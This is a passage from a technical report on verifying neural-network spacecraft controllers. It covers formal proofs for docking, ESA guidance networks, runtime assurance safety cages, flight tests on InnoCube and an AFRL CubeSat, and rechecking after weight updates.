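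One remedy is to split the input ranges into smaller pieces. If the program handles d from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 0.5 separately, the combined result narrows to between −0.1 and 0.7. Using four pieces narrows it to between 0 and 0.6. But halving the range of every input produces 16 boxes to check for a network with four inputs and 4,096 for one with twelve, and a single halving is rarely enough. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) reduces the work by splitting most finely where the function curves most.

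Programs can also track formulas instead of plain ranges, so that 2d − d simplifies to d and the bound is exact. This works unless a unit might be either on or off. If d could lie between −0.1 and 0.3, max(0, d) equals zero when d is negative and d otherwise, so the program must either approximate or treat the two cases separately. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) used formulas for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, and plain ranges for the simple calculations before and after them.

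Checking every case separately gives an exact answer, but a network with 40 such units has 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion. Good programs can rule out most of them in bulk. Still, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. A language model that reads weights might suggest which cases to examine, but the proof would still have to cover all of them.

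### From one command to a whole manoeuvre

A controller can issue only permitted commands and still cause a collision. A 12 kg spacecraft with 1 newton of thrust needs six seconds and 1.5 metres to stop from half a metre per second. If it is moving that fast one metre from its target, no permitted command can prevent the impact, and the mistake happened several steps earlier. Engineers therefore have to verify the network together with the spacecraft's motion. With x for the spacecraft's state (its position and velocity, for example) and g for its equations of motion, the loop is

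x(next) = g(x(now), f(x(now)))

In reachability analysis, a program starts with the set of all permitted starting states and calculates a set that contains every state the spacecraft could be in one step later. It repeats this for each later step and also covers the motion between commands. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, no trajectory can reach one. If a new set fits inside the previous one, every later set will too, so the proof holds for all time.

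Loose bounds are even more of a problem in a control loop, where they can widen at every step. For example, a controller might halve an error x at each step by applying the command u = −0.5 · x. If the error starts between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and plain interval arithmetic puts the next error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the calculated range extends to about ±58, while the real error is below 0.001. The range grows because the calculation does not account for the fact that a positive error always comes with a negative command.

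A certificate function avoids following the trajectory at all. It assigns a number V(x) to each state, somewhat like an amount of energy. For two thresholds β < α and a small positive ε, engineers prove three conditions:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state.
- From any state with V(x) ≤ β outside the goal, V falls by at least ε in one step.

The spacecraft can then never reach an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. If V has a minimum, the spacecraft must also eventually reach the goal, because V cannot keep falling forever. Each condition concerns at most one step, however long the manoeuvre takes. Finding a suitable V is difficult. Mandal and colleagues trained a second network to serve as V. Whenever the verification program found a counterexample, they added nearby points to the training data and trained both networks again.

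### Proofs for docking controllers

Most of the published proofs for spacecraft controllers concern the same simulated task. A 12 kg spacecraft approaches another in a plane, and a network that receives its position and velocity sets a thrust of up to 1 newton in each of two directions. The speed limit depends on the distance to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 m/s + 2n · distance

Here n is the rate at which the target orbits the Earth, 0.001027 radians per second. The limit is 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres and falls to 0.2 at the target.

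Mandal and colleagues proved that their controller docks the spacecraft and keeps to this limit from anywhere in a square extending 11 metres from the target in each direction. The controller consists of five networks that take over from one another as the spacecraft gets closer. Each has two layers of 20 units and about 560 weights. Training and proof took just over 5.7 hours. With a single network, the team never succeeded beyond 3 metres within its 12-hour time limit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof of this kind for docking as state of the art, but also as a sign that current methods suit only systems with few inputs, few commands and simple motion.

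Reachability analysis did worse at first, producing no formal guarantee for this task, according to *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024). An annual competition for verification programs has used a larger controller. It has two layers of 256 units, according to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), and so about 68,000 weights. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entrant in 2025 proved the speed limit for the whole starting region.

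In November 2026, Kresse and colleagues reported reachability proofs for three controllers over a region larger than the competition's. The spacecraft may start 70 to 120 metres from the target in each direction, moving at up to 0.28 metres per second in each. The proofs cover more than 850 one-second steps, until the spacecraft has docked on every possible trajectory. They also cover the time between steps, whereas the proof by Mandal and colleagues checks the speed only at each step.

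This success comes mainly from the network's design, which uses small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. Each table has six yes-or-no inputs and stores an answer for each of the 64 combinations. The network first rounds its inputs to a limited number of levels, which divides the possible states into cells, more than 300 million in the docking task. The command is the same throughout each cell, so the program can run the network and record the exact command, and it needs approximate bounds only for the spacecraft's motion.

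When a proof fails, the program looks for a safer command in the cell where the trouble occurs. If no command can help by then, it goes back one step and tries there, and so on. It then patches the cells concerned and leaves the rest of the controller unchanged.

| Controller | Sampled runs within the limit, from the proved region | Sampled runs within the limit, from a 130-metre circle | Cells changed | Hours for proof and repair |
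|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 100% | 95.6% | 0 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 75.9% | 96.0% | 3,309 | 1.09 |

Controller 3 was clearly unsafe, and the repair gave it a guarantee that no amount of sampling could provide. Controller 1 had passed every simulated run, but five of its cells still had to be changed before the proof succeeded. Those cells may have contained a rare fault, or the bounds may have been too loose to show that they were safe. The program cannot determine which, but changing five cells is such a small repair that it hardly matters.

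People could easily misread the proof for Controller 2. The original version passed, but it broke the speed limit in 4.4% of runs that began on a circle around the target, and most of that circle lies outside the proved region. A guarantee of safe docking that did not state the starting region would be wrong, and the spacecraft needs another way to reach that region.

Patching also changes a controller's behaviour less than retraining does. Kresse and colleagues compared the two on a simulated car that follows another car. The patches changed the controller's command in 8% of states, while retraining on the counterexamples changed it in 97% of states for the same kind of network and 48% for an ordinary one. With fewer changes, more of the earlier test results still apply.

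The method needs a controller that gives a single command throughout each cell. Kresse and colleagues tried it only on lookup tables, which are one way to build such a controller. An ordinary network is unsuitable because its command can vary continuously with its inputs, so a team would have to choose a suitable design from the start. Engineers can try to train ordinary networks in ways that make the proof easier, but the results so far are modest. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* that such training improved their controllers' performance and robustness but was limited in scope and usefulness.

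The number of inputs is a harder limit. Docking in two dimensions involves four numbers, but a real spacecraft needs at least twelve, for its position, velocity, orientation and turn rate in three dimensions. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to such systems the most important remaining challenge. Until someone solves it, a team may find it easier to prove that a simple monitor will override the network in time than to verify the network itself.

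### ESA's guidance and control networks

ESA's Advanced Concepts Team works on guidance and control networks, which calculate a spacecraft's thrust directly from its position, velocity and mass. On most missions, engineers calculate the best path on the ground and send it to the spacecraft, where a controller follows it. If the spacecraft drifts off the path, the controller steers it back, even when a new path would use less fuel. A guidance and control network replaces both the path and the controller. *Pretrained Approximators for Low-Thrust Trajectory Cost and Reachability* (2026) traces the idea to work by Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo.

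Engineers often train these networks to imitate optimal trajectories, using from about ten thousand to millions of them. Izzo, Blazquez and colleagues (2023) reviewed the field in *Optimality Principles in Spacecraft Neural Guidance and Control* and listed the verification of requirements among the problems that needed much more research. The team has since worked through two requirements for simulated landings.

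| | Asteroid Psyche | Comet 67P |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Height at which the requirement applies | 1 km | 250 m |
| Highest permitted speed | 15 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Share of cases that must comply | 95% | 99% |
| Uncertainty at the start | ±5% in mass | ±25 m in position, ±0.1 kg in mass |
| Calculated result | At most 15 m/s in 98% of cases | Below 0.23 m/s in 99.76% of cases |

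The Psyche result comes from Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, and the comet result from Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025), in *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*. Both start with one planned landing and calculate how its outcome changes when the starting conditions do. If the spacecraft starts with a deviation δ, such as a little extra mass, the change in its final speed is approximately

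a₁ · δ + a₂ · δ² + a₃ · δ³ + …

The coefficients come from the equations of motion with the network included. Because a heavier spacecraft reaches the given height at a different time, the method also solves for the time of arrival. The team can then use the coefficients to work out the spread of final speeds without simulating each case. In the 2025 examples, the calculation typically took minutes.

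These results are more informative than a set of samples, but unlike the docking results, they are not proofs. The formula leaves out the higher powers of δ, and a proof would need a bound on their sum. Origer and colleagues estimate how large δ can be before the formula becomes unreliable, but only approximately and for one variable at a time, whereas position and mass vary together in the comet landing. Both groups check their results against random simulations, the method their work is meant to improve on. Izzo and colleagues write that their calculation certifies the network, but also that a fully rigorous proof remains an open challenge in the general case.

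The 98% for Psyche also depends on assuming that the final speeds follow a bell curve. The team spread the starting masses evenly across their range. If the final speeds were spread evenly too, the published average and variation would put the fastest arrival at about 13.9 metres per second, and every case would comply. The network passes under either assumption, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

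ESA describes a way to close the gap. The method divides the starting conditions into regions and calculates a formula for each. It then uses interval arithmetic to bound the formula's values and adds an overestimate of what the formula leaves out. This gives a bound that is guaranteed for every starting condition in the region. The project page illustrates the method for the motion of one spacecraft relative to another but gives no numbers, so the docking proofs are still better evidence that engineers can rigorously verify a spacecraft controller.

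### Images, physical models and requirements

All these controllers receive a few numbers with a clear physical meaning, but a cloud filter receives an image, and nobody can write down the set of all images that are at least 70% cloud. Engineers also cannot use the network's weights to prove that the filter meets the 1.2% limit on lost images, because checking that limit requires data from orbit.

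Engineers can still prove narrower properties. They could take one test image and show that the filter's decision stays the same at every brightness from 80% to 100% of the original, which would cover the dimming caused by a moderately worn camera. Only the brightness varies, so the program has one range to split instead of thousands. But the proof applies only to that image, and it shows that the decision is consistent, not that it is correct. If the filter mistakes a salt flat for cloud, the proof may only show that it makes the same mistake when the image is dimmer.

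A more ambitious approach is to describe images by their causes. *Hyperlyve* (2026), a paper on proving that controllers are stable, cites 2022 work by Katz and colleagues that verifies camera-based controllers using generative models, which are networks that produce images. If such a model produces images of the target from three numbers (its distance, angle and lighting level), engineers can state the property in terms of those numbers and verify the generative model and the controller as a single network. The proof covers only images the generative model can produce, so it doesn't cover glare if the model never produces images of sunlight glinting off a solar panel.

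Controllers with simple inputs have a different weakness, because a proof about a spacecraft's motion applies to the equations used to model it. Both docking proofs assume a mass of exactly 12 kg. At that mass, one second of full thrust changes the speed by 0.083 metres per second, but if burning fuel has reduced the mass to 10.8 kg, the change is 0.093 metres per second. A controller that stays just below the speed limit in the proof could therefore exceed it in orbit.

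Engineers usually deal with this uncertainty by including it in the proof. For example, they can let the spacecraft's mass lie anywhere between 10.8 and 13.2 kg and require the property to hold for every mass in between. The calculated sets become larger and the proof harder, but a successful proof covers the real spacecraft as long as its mass is in that range. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) allows for delays, actuator limits and motion missing from the model, provided engineers can bound their effects. Its method lies between detailed proofs that become unmanageable for large networks and proofs that need little computation but treat the whole network as a single amplification factor and often give bounds that are too loose.

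Only measurements of the actual spacecraft can show that the chosen ranges are right. Space engineers are better placed than most to make them, because they test mass, thrusters and flexibility extensively before launch. Izzo and colleagues list exceptions, including sloshing fuel, missed thruster firings and the poorly known shapes of asteroids. A failed thruster would break the assumptions of either docking proof, so engineers would need another proof, with that thruster removed, to cover control after such a failure.

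Engineers can also prove that a network meets a requirement that is itself mistaken. While choosing a network size, Mandal and colleagues trained a controller with two layers of four units. It kept to the speed limit in all 4,000 simulated runs but docked in only 10% of them. Engineers might well have proved that this controller always obeys the speed limit, even though it usually failed to dock. This is why both teams also proved that their controllers reach the target. But they count the spacecraft as docked if it enters a square 70 centimetres wide without exceeding the speed limit. Their equations leave out its orientation, so it could satisfy every proved property and still arrive with its docking port facing away.

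If a docking requirement omits the angle between the ports, neither a proof nor tests based on that requirement would reveal the omission. But a proof requires engineers to write the requirement as a formula first, and a reviewer who knows that docking ports have to face each other can see that the angle is missing.

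## Limiting what a network can do to the spacecraft

Proofs about spacecraft controllers cover only networks with a few inputs, and assume a known mass and working thrusters. Advocates of containment argue that system engineers do not need such a proof if simpler, verified parts of the spacecraft stop the network's errors from causing harm. The engineers would then have to understand those parts and the possible harm, but not the network.

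An incident with a human pilot illustrates the argument. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system used the aircraft's position and motion, a map of the terrain and a manoeuvre that engineers had tested in advance, so it could work even though nobody had verified what the pilot would do.

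The same reasoning applies to a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a more complex main controller does not make the safety check harder to verify, and that in principle engineers can change the controller without repeating the verification. A proof for a network of 68,000 weights is far harder than one for 560 weights, but a single braking rule could limit both networks. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) proposes this division for deep-space missions, with a verified shield limiting a capable learned guidance system.

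### From failure modes to safety rules

ECSS recommends that engineers begin with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each component could fail and work out the consequences, both locally and for the whole spacecraft. They can do this before training the network, because the analysis deals with the network's function and its connections to other components. The network may fail to perform its function, perform it wrongly or perform it at the wrong time. Its inputs and outputs may also be wrong in amount, value, range or type.

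For a network that estimates the distance to another spacecraft from camera images, the analysis might begin like this.

| Failure | Effect on the spacecraft | Possible safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate arrives | It continues on its last command | After three seconds, use other sensors |
| The estimate is too long | It brakes too late and may hit the target | Reject estimates outside independent bounds |
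| The estimate is too short | It brakes early and wastes fuel | Reject estimates outside independent bounds |
| The estimate arrives late | It acts on an old position | Reject estimates more than one second old |
| The estimate is negative | The controller may behave unpredictably | Reject the value before the controller uses it |

The same rule would apply whether an estimate is too long because of glare that was missing from the training images, a worn camera or a network weight damaged by radiation, so the analysis does not have to establish the cause. This is a considerable advantage over testing, where engineers have to think of a cause such as glare before they can test for it.

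The safety cage is a set of safety rules, each with a condition and a response. The condition has to become true early enough to prevent an accident, so engineers define a warning zone between normal operation and the accident. The response either blocks a change or forces one. For example, if a network controls the pressure in a propulsion system, one rule could block any command for a pressure above the pipes' limit, and another could open a relief valve if the measured pressure came close to that limit. ECSS advises engineers to choose, for each failure, the response that restricts the network least and is easiest to build.

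The rules also restore part of the trace that the network breaks. A reviewer can follow a link from the requirement to avoid collisions, through the hazard of overestimating distance, to the code that rejects such estimates and its tests. The reviewer can then see what prevents a bad estimate from causing a collision, though not how the network estimates distance. The cage needs stricter engineering in return, as any compensating provision does. For category B applications, ECSS also suggests limiting the power supplies, memory and data connections that the cage shares with the network, so that one fault cannot disable both.

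Engineers used such monitors long before they needed them for neural networks. ECSS cites a railway signalling system described in 1991, in which one program checked the commands of another, and a 2003 study that applied the idea to autonomous spacecraft.

### A Kalman filter around a distance estimate

In the ECSS handbook's rendezvous example, a spacecraft approaches a target in orbit, and a network estimates the distance from images. Because a collision would be catastrophic, the engineers add a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts a quantity from its past values and known motion, then corrects the prediction with each new measurement. The filter also calculates the uncertainty in its estimates, which the engineers can use to set bounds on the network's estimate.

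The handbook gives no figures, but a simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the filter puts the target 100 metres away and the spacecraft is approaching at 0.3 metres per second. Ten seconds later, the predicted distance is 97 metres. If the prediction has a variance P of 0.36 m² and the network's estimates have a variance R of 0.64 m², a common test accepts an estimate z when

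|z − 97| ≤ 3 · √(P + R) = 3 m

An estimate of 98.5 metres passes. The filter then moves its value P / (P + R), or 36%, of the way towards the estimate, to 97.54 metres. An estimate of 108 metres fails and raises an alarm. The spacecraft's fault-handling software can then continue with only the other sensors or start a manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Engineers investigate the network once the spacecraft is operating normally again.

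The test works well against sudden errors, but a slow one can get through if the filter has no other source of distance measurements. Suppose the network's error grows by half a metre with each estimate. The filter follows the estimates, and the gap between its prediction and the next estimate settles at about 1.4 metres, well below the limit of 3, so no alarm sounds. After 20 estimates, the target is 40 metres away, but the network's estimate is 50 and the filter's value is within a metre of that. A laser rangefinder accurate to 2 metres would reveal the error, so the bounds should come at least partly from an instrument that does not depend on the network.

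### Conventional software as the check

A second network could also supply a distance, but a common cause could make both networks fail, so ECSS warns, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". If each network is wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01%. If half of each network's errors come from a shared cause, such as sunlight reflecting off the target, both are wrong on at least 0.5%, or 50 times as often. The second network would also add failures of its own, and engineers would have to explain why they trusted it, as they do for the first.

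In another example from ECSS, a network estimates a lander's height above the Moon to decide when to fire the engine. Firing too late would probably destroy the lander, while firing too early would mostly waste fuel. The engineers run a less precise conventional algorithm in parallel and compare the results. They also check whether the incoming data resemble the training data, to judge how far to trust the network. The conventional algorithm takes priority close to the ground, where an error is most dangerous, so the lander uses the network's precision while there is still time to correct a mistake.

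The advice still allows some uses of a learned monitor. A network that warns operators about unusual images can be helpful even if it sometimes misses one, as long as the spacecraft stays safe without the warning. But if only a learned monitor can trigger the switch to a backup, the spacecraft's safety depends on machine learning again.

### Runtime assurance for a controller

Bounds on an estimate are not enough for a network that fires thrusters, since a permitted command can make a collision unavoidable several seconds later. A runtime assurance filter sits between the network and the thrusters and checks where each command would lead. For a spacecraft moving straight towards an obstacle, Hobbs and colleagues derive a simple safety condition:

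speed² ≤ 2 · distance · braking

Here, braking is the greatest deceleration the thrusters can produce. If the condition holds, the spacecraft can still stop in time. The filter passes a command if the condition will still hold one step later.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe two ways to handle a command that fails the check. A switching filter replaces it with a command from a verified backup controller. An optimising filter alters it as little as possible, by choosing the command u that minimises

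(u − network's command)²

among all the commands that keep the spacecraft safe.

The spacecraft in the docking proofs has a mass of 12 kg and a thrust of 1 newton. It can decelerate at up to 1/12, or 0.083, metres per second squared, so it needs 6 · speed² metres to stop. In this example, it is 1.6 metres from an obstacle and approaching at 0.4 metres per second. The table shows its situation one second after each of four commands, ignoring the small effects of orbital motion.

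| Command | Speed in m/s | Distance left in m | Distance needed to stop in m | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 N away from the obstacle | 0.317 | 1.242 | 0.602 | Yes |
| No thrust | 0.400 | 1.200 | 0.960 | Yes |
| 0.5 N towards it | 0.442 | 1.179 | 1.170 | Yes, barely |
| 1 N towards it | 0.483 | 1.158 | 1.402 | No |

If the network commands no thrust, the filter passes the command unchanged. If it commands 1 newton towards the obstacle, a switching filter replaces this with full braking, while an optimising filter reduces it to just over 0.5 newtons.

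The altered command is safe but leaves almost no safety margin, so the spacecraft must brake nearly as hard as it can in the following second. Practical optimising filters avoid this by limiting how quickly the margin may shrink. At the start, the margin is 1.6 − 0.96 = 0.64 metres. If the filter lets the margin shrink by at most 50% in one second, it changes the network's command to gentle braking of about 0.2 newtons.

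Dunlap and colleagues apply runtime assurance to docking in three dimensions, using the same kind of speed limit as the docking proofs. They prove that, for their chosen mass and thrust, the spacecraft can always slow down fast enough to stay within the limit. The filter can therefore check the limit directly instead of simulating a braking manoeuvre.

For more complicated motion, engineers often cannot find such a formula. Before passing each command, the filter can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre and check that the manoeuvre ends somewhere known to be safe. Near another spacecraft, it could end on an elliptical path around that spacecraft that requires no fuel. Errors in the simulation grow with the length of the manoeuvre, and running the simulation takes computing time, which is scarce on radiation-resistant processors. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement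 Learning and Run Time* (2024) reports tests of both networks and filters on such hardware.

### Flights on InnoCube and the AFRL CubeSat

A neural network first turned the satellite InnoCube in October 2025. According to *LeLaR*, conventional software formed an active safety cage around the network. It capped the speed of the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite, and how quickly the network could change that speed. If the satellite turned faster than 20° per second about any axis, the software would immediately switch the network off and put the satellite into a safe idle state.

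The team tightened the limits shortly before the first test. During training, the network could change a wheel's speed by up to 336 revolutions per minute each second, but the software allowed only 50 in that test. Without any change to its weights, the network still brought the satellite to within 1° of its target in 114 seconds. However, training had set no limit on the satellite's turn rate, so the network might have exceeded 20° per second on a larger turn and triggered the shutdown. The team therefore trained it further with the new limits included.

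On 28 July 2026, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced that a network trained by reinforcement learning had controlled the orientation of a CubeSat within a single orbit and without human intervention. The satellite also carried a watchdog, which detects when the network is approaching an unverified situation, and guardrails, AFRL's term for runtime assurance. Both ran in shadow deployment, so the team could see how they would have responded, but neither could control the satellite.

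*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, by engineers from the Aerospace Corporation, AFRL and two universities, appears to describe the same flight. The network only chose directions, and ordinary attitude software turned the satellite. Before launching the experiment, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with additional flight hardware. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the commanded directions and showed that commands were arriving too often for the satellite to settle between them. A guardrail might have prevented harm from either fault but would not have corrected them.

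The satellite had to point within 30° of a target direction and keep its sensor at least 45° from the Sun. As the Sun approached the target direction, the network turned the sensor away. From about 1,250 seconds, the satellite no longer met the pointing requirement but still met the Sun requirement. This was sensible and possibly unavoidable. If the Sun comes within 15° of the target direction, every direction within 30° of the target is less than 45° from the Sun, so no controller can meet both requirements.

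The watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that the engineers fitted to simulation results. It uses values from inside the network to predict whether the satellite will meet its requirements. Its prediction began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite lost its target. That would be enough time for a backup to take over, but a backup would not have helped if the geometry made the task impossible. One run is also too few to show how often the watchdog gives false alarms or misses a failure. ECSS advises engineers to keep fitted models like this one out of a safety cage.

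The engineers left the guardrail results to a later publication. The network kept the sensor away from the Sun on its own, so the flight is not evidence that the guardrails would have stopped a bad command. Better evidence of interventions in flight comes from aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests on an F-16 in which a runtime assurance filter supervised a human pilot. The filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and location, and altered the pilot's unsafe commands as little as possible. The tests support the method, but a satellite has different sensors, much weaker actuators and no pilot on board who can switch off a faulty filter.

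A satellite's guardrails may also have less control than those on the F-16. When a network supplies only directions, as on the AFRL CubeSat, a filter at that level cannot directly limit torque or turn rate. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* notes that such guardrails tend to intervene unnecessarily. Engineers get finer control if they can place the filter after the attitude software, but another company may have supplied that software.

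### Hazards that no rule covers

A cage enforces only the rules that someone wrote, just as a proof covers only the requirement it starts from. For a cloud filter, engineers may be unable to write the most important rule, which is to stop the network from discarding clear images. To enforce that rule, the cage would have to tell clear images from cloudy ones, and a program that could do this reliably could replace the network.

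*Glass Box at Orbit* (Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav, 2026) proposes a cage of conventional software for satellites that run such networks. The cage has so far only been simulated. Before the satellite acts on a network's decision, the cage approves the decision, replaces it with a safe default or blocks it. Among other conditions, the battery charge must be above 20%, the temperature between −20 and 70 °C and the collision probability below 1 in 10,000. A network that filters out cloudy images could meet these three conditions while discarding every clear image. The cage protects the satellite but not the data, so engineers still need to check a sample of the rejected images.

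Advocates can reply that the serious hazards to a spacecraft are fairly few and well known. It can run out of power or fuel, overheat, spin too fast, lose contact with the ground or hit something. Engineers have protected conventional spacecraft against these hazards for decades, and a network more often adds new causes of them than new kinds of harm. This argument is strong for a satellite flying alone but weaker for one that repairs or refuels another, where the harm depends on details of contact that engineers have less experience specifying.

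A written rule can also be too strict. Another rule proposed by Barma and colleagues requires power generation to exceed the satellite's consumption by at least half a watt. If generation means solar power, as their equations suggest, the rule would prevent the network from running whenever the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, even with a full battery. Engineers can find such a mistake by reading the rule and correct it without retraining the network.

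### Rescues that cause harm

The response to a warning can be dangerous. ECSS cautions that a backup may take the system through other unsafe states on the way to a safe one. Many satellites respond to faults by turning their solar panels towards the Sun. If the AFRL CubeSat took the shortest route to that orientation, its sensor might pass through the 45° zone that the network had avoided.

Switching a controller off does not necessarily stop the motion. A satellite turning faster than 20° per second makes a full turn in less than 18 seconds, and with no air to slow it, it will keep turning after the network has stopped. Something else, such as the magnetic coils that InnoCube carries, has to slow it. A switching filter can also alternate rapidly between the network and the backup, which wears out valves and wheels. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in use until the spacecraft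 meets a separate condition for returning control to the network.

The cage also relies on its own sensors and model of the spacecraft. In the braking example, the filter passes a command of 0.5 newtons towards the obstacle because it calculates that the spacecraft can then stop in 1.17 metres, and 1.18 metres remain. If the braking thruster has weakened to 0.8 newtons, the spacecraft needs 1.46 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 0.19 metres per second. Engineers can allow for this by using the weakest plausible thrust in the calculation. With 0.8 newtons, the stopping distance becomes 7.5 · speed², and the filter rejects the command.

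Bad sensor data can be more dangerous than a weak thruster. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a failed navigation unit on an F-16 could cause the rescue system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers of that system therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not start a rescue if one of its supporting subsystems has failed. On a spacecraft, engineers therefore have to analyse how the system that limits the network could itself fail, and test the backup from every state in which that system might activate it.

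Rules can also conflict. Avoiding a collision might require a burn that uses the fuel reserved for the end of the mission. Hobbs and colleagues describe one aircraft design that deals with the most critical danger first, even if this breaks a less important limit. Designing all the rules together can produce a better manoeuvre, but it costs more and takes longer. Separate rules are easier to verify, but engineers must take particular care over the software that chooses between them.

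Dunlap and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The network is plan A, and a filter that corrects individual commands is plan B. If the filter is not enough, or operators want time to investigate, plan C moves the spacecraft onto a safe path and keeps it there. Plan D is meant to prevent the loss of the spacecraft, for example by turning its solar panels to the Sun. Most errors should then need only a small correction, and the spacecraft makes its most disruptive manoeuvres only in an emergency.

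### A safe spacecraft that fails its mission

In the braking example, the filter would prevent a collision even if the network always commanded full thrust towards the target, but the spacecraft might never dock. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

A backup that can complete the task can also protect the mission. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* distinguishes such backups from those that only prevent an accident, and AFRL's research programme, described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, aims for runtime assurance that keeps the spacecraft on its mission. Even when a team has a good conventional backup, a network can be worthwhile if it usually performs better. If the network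 uses 10% less fuel than the backup, all manoeuvres are equally demanding, and the backup flies 5% of them, the mission uses 9.5% less fuel than it would with the backup alone.

The benefit disappears if the cage takes over too often. While the F-16 system was being developed, one pilot said that a single unnecessary rescue would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. Spacecraft operators might also disable a cage that keeps interrupting observations unnecessarily.

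Engineers can therefore set requirements for how often the cage intervenes as well as for its safety. For example, they might allow the backup to take over in no more than 2% of manoeuvres. Recording the network's inputs and outputs at each takeover, as ECSS recommends, would let them tell bad commands from false alarms. If bad commands alone cause takeovers in more than 2% of manoeuvres, the network has failed its requirement, even if it has never endangered the spacecraft.

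## What must be checked again when weights change after launch

If bad commands keep triggering the backup, or an ageing camera makes the cloud filter discard clear images, engineers may decide to retrain the network and send up new weights. Most of what they knew about the network came from examining the old weights. Before launch, a team can combine all four approaches with little extra effort. The differences between the approaches first matter at a weight update (any change to the weights after launch), because how much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the approach.

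### A software patch and a weight update

Suppose the hand-written cloud filter discards clear images of Greenland. A programmer adds two lines so that a bright pixel counts as cloud only if it is also bright in a shortwave infrared band, where snow looks dark. A reviewer can trace these lines to the routine that computes the cloud fraction, the requirement behind it and its tests. Images without bright pixels take the same path through the program as before, so their results cannot change. The few remaining checks include whether the routine finishes in time and does not alter other programs' memory.

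*SateLight* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how precisely engineers can compare two versions of conventional software. The system finds the changed lines in text files, such as Python programs, and the changed blocks of bytes in compiled files. The ground station sends only these differences, and software on the satellite uses them to rebuild the new version from the old one. If the update fails, the satellite returns to the last stable version. All ten applications in the tests were updated correctly, meaning that the satellite ended up with the version the ground intended, whether or not that version does what its users want. The team also tried the system on BUPT-2, a satellite in orbit.

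The same comparison is much less useful for a retrained filter, because retraining can slightly change nearly all of a million weights. A weight in the first layer typically affects the calculation for every part of every image, so no group of images is certain to get the same results as before.

Changing only the weights leaves the tested software around the network unchanged, which reduces the risk of new programming errors, as *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) points out. But unchanged software can still behave differently when it receives different data. The payload in that paper maps water in satellite images, and conventional software then converts each map into outlines. For one large image, the conversion took 17 seconds when the map came from a convolutional network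 and 59 seconds when it came from a simple colour formula, because the formula's map was noisier and had more small patches to outline. The formula's outlines also took up five times as much space. New weights that produce noisier maps could slow the unchanged software in the same way, so engineers need to measure the running time and output size again.

### Evidence that survives an update

| Approach | What survives | What engineers must produce again |
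|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the network | The reviewers' questions and test cases | Readings of the weights, explanations of single answers, measured responses |
| Tracing data and training | Requirements, operational domain, reasons for thresholds, records of unchanged data | The link from the data to the new weights, and all test results |
| Proving properties | The property written as a formula, and the spacecraft model if it is still accurate | The proof |
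| Limiting effects | The safety rules, with their proofs and tests | Any setting that depends on how the old network behaved |

When weights change, the findings from direct review of the network lose more of their validity than those from other checks. Retraining can reorder the units in a layer, so a reviewer cannot assume that the unit that responded to ice still does. Reviewing only the changed weights makes sense if someone deliberately altered a few, but not after ordinary retraining. Some measurements are quick to repeat, such as how strongly a controller responds to pointing error and turn rate near its target.

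Most of the trace remains valid after the weights change, but the test images become less useful each time they are used. ECSS advises teams to use the test set only once, to evaluate the best candidate. If a team trains five updates and keeps the one that scores best on the same images, it is partly choosing a network that happens to suit those images, so the score overstates the network's performance. Each update therefore needs to be tested on some images that were not used to choose it.

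A proof is made for one set of weights, but repeating it for new ones need not take long. The published docking proofs took between a quarter of an hour and six hours, including training or repair. Engineers who used a certificate function can first check whether the old function also works for the new network, which is easier than finding another. A proof with some margin may still hold for the new weights. If it allows for errors of up to 0.05 newtons in every thrust command, it also covers any new network whose commands always stay within 0.05 newtons of the old network's. Using the margin this way, however, leaves none for errors in the thrusters themselves.

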